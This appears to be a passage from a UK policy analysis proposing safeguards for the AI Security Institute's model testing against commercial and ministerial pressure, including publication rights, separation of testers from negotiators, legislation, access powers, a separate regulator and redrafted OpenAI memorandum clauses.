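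This mainly weakens premise 5, that a single agreement strengthens the pressures, because readers could judge the testing separately from the commercial work. It would also show how much the government stands to lose by offending a company, but would not reduce that loss. It would take some staff time and cause some embarrassment, especially over Cohere. But a minister who must report results every year has one more reason to want the commercial projects to succeed, so the institute, rather than the minister, should write the part on testing.

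MPs have been asking for parts of such an account since 2024. Ministers have not opposed openness in principle, but when asked for deliverables in March 2026, Narayan referred MPs to the published texts.

### Separate terms and a right to publish

A separate testing agreement also addresses premise 5. The institute's research memorandum with Google DeepMind shows that a company will sign one, and the only drawbacks are another negotiation and perhaps some loss of bargaining power. The benefit depends on the agreement's terms, and a written right to publish would be the most useful addition.

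Such a right would let the institute decide whether and when to release a finding about a model. The company could correct errors in a draft, ask for time to fix a fault, and ask the institute to leave out trade secrets. This would weaken premise 3, that the department can influence the institute, because a minister could not quietly withhold a result. It would also stop a company from negotiating over whether findings are published each time it handed over a model.

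However, a company risks more by giving testers access if it cannot prevent a damaging report. The right to publish therefore strengthens premise 1, that a bad assessment can harm a company, and might lead some companies to share less.

Publication can depend on decisions made outside the institute. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs, and quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, so the decision to release it was his.

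At the same session, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but readers can judge redactions only if they know who asked for them and why. The institute's terms could require it to state in each report anything it removed at a company's request.

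### A barrier between testers and negotiators

Existing rules keep an official who owns shares in a company away from decisions about it. A barrier would apply the same idea to officials who negotiate deals. Anyone negotiating a purchase or an investment with OpenAI, for example, could not see the institute's unpublished results on OpenAI's models or comment on the institute's drafts. This would weaken premise 3 and make the government's commercial hopes (premise 2) less dangerous.

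The barrier should not stop the institute from warning departments. The GOV.UK Chat team needed the institute's advice on attacks, and a buyer should know a model's weaknesses before signing a contract. The institute could send buyers its finished findings, accept only written comments in return, and keep those comments on record. This would slow some projects, and a negotiator might occasionally agree to something a tester could have warned against.

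The barrier would be harder to apply to senior people. On 13 October the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence to MPs alongside two senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). One was Alexandra Jones, who leads science, innovation and growth at BIST, the department responsible for AI investment. A barrier between her staff and the testers would be simple because they work in different departments. The other was Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for both the institute and the use of AI in public services. She would be on both sides of the barrier, as would Narayan, a minister in both departments.

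Khlaaf's demand to insulate evaluation from industry partnerships is the closest public call for such a rule. Narayan has instead stressed coordination. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that the central question was how to treat adoption "in sync" with security and safety, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. He could accept a barrier and still pursue coordination, since coordination does not require negotiators to see draft test results.

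### Moving the institute out of a growth department

The government has already tried part of this remedy by breaking up DSIT. The breakup weakened premise 2 for investment but not for public services, and it caused some months of confusion in Whitehall.

Burnham has since announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its risks. It is reasonable to combine the two aims again at this level, because somebody has to weigh growth against safety, and a Prime Minister answers to Parliament for both. The danger is that somebody changes the findings before they reach him.

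The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The body would improve testing methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments of AI systems and their developers. The paper opposes turning it into a regulator.

An arm's-length body would weaken premise 3 more than another change of department would, because its staff would not report to a minister who also wanted a company's investment. But it might have less contact with the Prime Minister, who received the institute's November letter one day and quoted it in public the next. It would also need new arrangements for handling secret information, and the need to handle such information was one of the original reasons for testing models inside government.

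### A legal basis

Without legislation, a minister could undo any of these arrangements. An Act of Parliament could define the institute's purpose, protect its director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, and guarantee its right to publish. These protections would not in themselves give the institute any power over companies, so they would weaken premise 3 but not premise 4, that the institute needs the companies' consent.

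The Act could also protect a tester who revealed that somebody had suppressed a result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included weak whistleblower protection among its ten gaps. Its inquiry had opened with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who left over safety concerns, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) recounts. The same protection would help civil servants just as much.

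The main drawback of a legal remit is that it would make the institute less flexible. In 2025 Kyle dropped bias from the institute's work just by announcing it, but under a legal remit he might have had to ask Parliament. Some people would welcome that requirement, but a remit written in 2023 might also have made it harder for the institute to take up new dangers quickly.

Governments have come close to legislating on frontier AI before. *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the conditions Rishi Sunak's ministers set for doing so. They would legislate if existing protections were no longer adequate, if they lost confidence that every company would carry out its voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. The gaps in access in September 2026 would make it hard for ministers to claim now that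 they are confident every company will carry out its voluntary measures.

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government agreed that an AI-specific law was needed. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The next month it signed the memorandum with Anthropic. In November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The timing explains why some people suspect that ministers gave up the law to please their new partners, but it does not show that they did.

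### Legal powers to demand access

Only a legal power to demand models would directly remove premise 4. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November, that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Of the ten gaps the report lists, the second is the lack of powers to obtain models and the third is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

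Several of the other gaps concern what happens after a test. The committee also wants a definition of unacceptable risk, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt a model's use. If Parliament passed only an access power, the institute could obtain a model and find a serious danger in it, but the company could still release the model.

The committee proposes combining targeted laws with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Its summary does not name the body that should have the power to demand models, but it describes the institute as "not a regulator". The committee also wants to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation the institute's work has relied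 on.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, like safety checks for aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that such a law could cause Britain to lose access to technology developed overseas, including technology it needs to defend itself.

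Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because British organisations mostly rent their AI from foreign companies, which could release a model late in Britain or not at all. His department is responsible for attracting AI investment, so he was speaking for the government's commercial role, although a minister without that responsibility could have made the same argument. His objection is stronger against a law that lets officials block a release than against one that gives testers a fixed period with a model and then lets the company release it.

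If the White House again asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, a British law requiring access would put OpenAI under conflicting demands from two governments, and it would probably obey its own. OpenAI could also withhold its models under a voluntary arrangement, but a company that breaks no law by refusing has less reason to leave the British market.

Other ministers have been less definite than Reynolds. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent assessments of AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and described the institute's role as building evidence for government decisions. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026)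 reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Burnham's own proposal is international. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he set out four principles for discussion before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

1. People must be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
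2. Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle is the closest to the institute's work. Burnham suggested that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would let them see problems early. But people who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share its outlook, so they would need an employer outside the company and the right to publish.

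The principles create no legal duties. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He hopes other countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and Business Quarter reported that he had kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish. For now, the government is seeking an international agreement rather than a British law on testing.

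### What compulsion could cost

The main objection to legal powers is that they could destroy the cooperation that makes testing useful. An Act can require a company to deliver a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to require an engineer to explain an odd result over the phone, mention a problem nobody has asked about, or share an unfinished safeguard for the institute to attack. If any admission could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer first.

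Giving the institute power to punish companies could also change its staff. It would need stricter limits on people moving between the institute and the industry, which would reduce one risk of capture but make it harder to hire people who know how the models work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself credits the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent.

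This is a good reason not to replace the present arrangements with compulsion alone, but a less persuasive argument against having any powers in reserve. Despite goodwill, the institute lost some early access for 17 days after the White House request became public, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Companies would also still have reasons to volunteer more than the law required, because the institute finds faults they want to fix.

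### A separate regulator

One answer to the objection is to give the powers to a separate regulator, which could require a company to submit a model, set the date and impose penalties for refusal. The institute would design and run the tests and continue its joint research with the company, while the regulator decided what to do about the results. The company's engineers could then speak fairly freely to the institute, because it could not fine their employer.

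The division would work only if both bodies had clear rules about sharing information. Companies would treat the institute as part of the regulator if it passed on everything it learned, but the regulator might miss a serious danger if the institute passed on nothing. The law could require the institute to report test results and immediate threats while letting it keep confidential what it learned in joint research.

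A separate regulator would remove most of premise 4 but strengthen premise 1. If a regulator could delay a model's release because of a bad result, that result could harm the company far more than it does now. The company and any minister hoping for its investment would then have more reason to put pressure on the testers, so the right to publish and the barrier would become more important.

The two bodies would also compete for the same small group of experts. Metreweli contrasted the institute's funding of £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. The recent Budget provided another £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, but increasing the number of people who can test these systems takes time as well as money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the national accreditation service could certify private testing firms against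 requirements the institute had helped to set. That would spread the work, but firms that depend on fees from AI companies would have their own conflict of interest.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new regulator. After more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, the committee concluded that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It also wants a dedicated AI Bill, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties.

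The committee wants the regulator to cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It made 20 recommendations, including due-diligence duties for developers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, not on hacking or biological weapons, so its regulator would need a wider remit to hold the powers discussed here. The regulator would still give people somewhere to take complaints about bias, which the institute no longer concentrates on.

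The campaign group ControlAI would make the institute the regulator. That would avoid duplicating its expertise, but it would put regulatory powers and voluntary research in one organisation, a combination that worries supporters of the present system. The proposal describes this regulator as independent but places it under DSIT, where it would have much the same conflict as the institute, with greater consequences.

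Some supporters of legislation want a much more limited law. In a House of Lords debate in June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer backed a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a common set of principles, and warned against repeating the slow progress of the Online Safety Act. Such a law would be quicker to pass, but it would leave the institute dependent on consent.

### A redraft of the OpenAI research section

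The government could improve the agreements without waiting for a law. Four plainer clauses could replace the research section of OpenAI's memorandum, in which every specific activity only "may" happen. The numbers of days in the clauses are illustrative.

1. **Access.** OpenAI will give the institute each new frontier model at least 30 days before release, including a version without safeguards. If it cannot, it will explain why in writing before the release, and the institute may publish the explanation.
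2. **Publication.** The institute decides what to publish about OpenAI's models, and when. OpenAI has ten working days to correct errors in a draft and to ask the institute to leave out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The institute will mark anything it leaves out at OpenAI's request.
3. **Separation.** Officials who negotiate purchases or investment with OpenAI will not see unpublished test results or comment on drafts. The institute may warn any public service that a fault puts in danger. Neither side will use test results as a bargaining point in talks about AI Growth Zones.
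4. **Duration and reporting.** These clauses will continue if the rest of the memorandum ends. Each year the institute will tell Parliament which models it requested, when it received them, and how many completed tests it has not published.

The first clause addresses the objection that the memorandum contains no clear promise of early access. OpenAI could still break that clause without penalty, and the institute could respond only by making the refusal of access public. If the American government had asked OpenAI to wait, the company might not be free to say so.

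The second clause would stop OpenAI from claiming that it had been promised a veto. The institute's own minister could still tell staff not to publish a report. That would breach the clause, but OpenAI would be unlikely to complain if the report was unfavourable to it.

Ministers could immediately impose most of the separation clause on their own officials without OpenAI's signature. Including it in the memorandum would make clear to the company that it should not raise a test result with the people negotiating over a data centre, though only those present would know if an executive did so anyway.

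The last clause would let the testing continue after a commercial failure such as the pause of Stargate UK, and would give MPs figures to ask about. A later government could still abandon the clause. If a confidential contract already lets OpenAI block publication, that contract would override the new promise.
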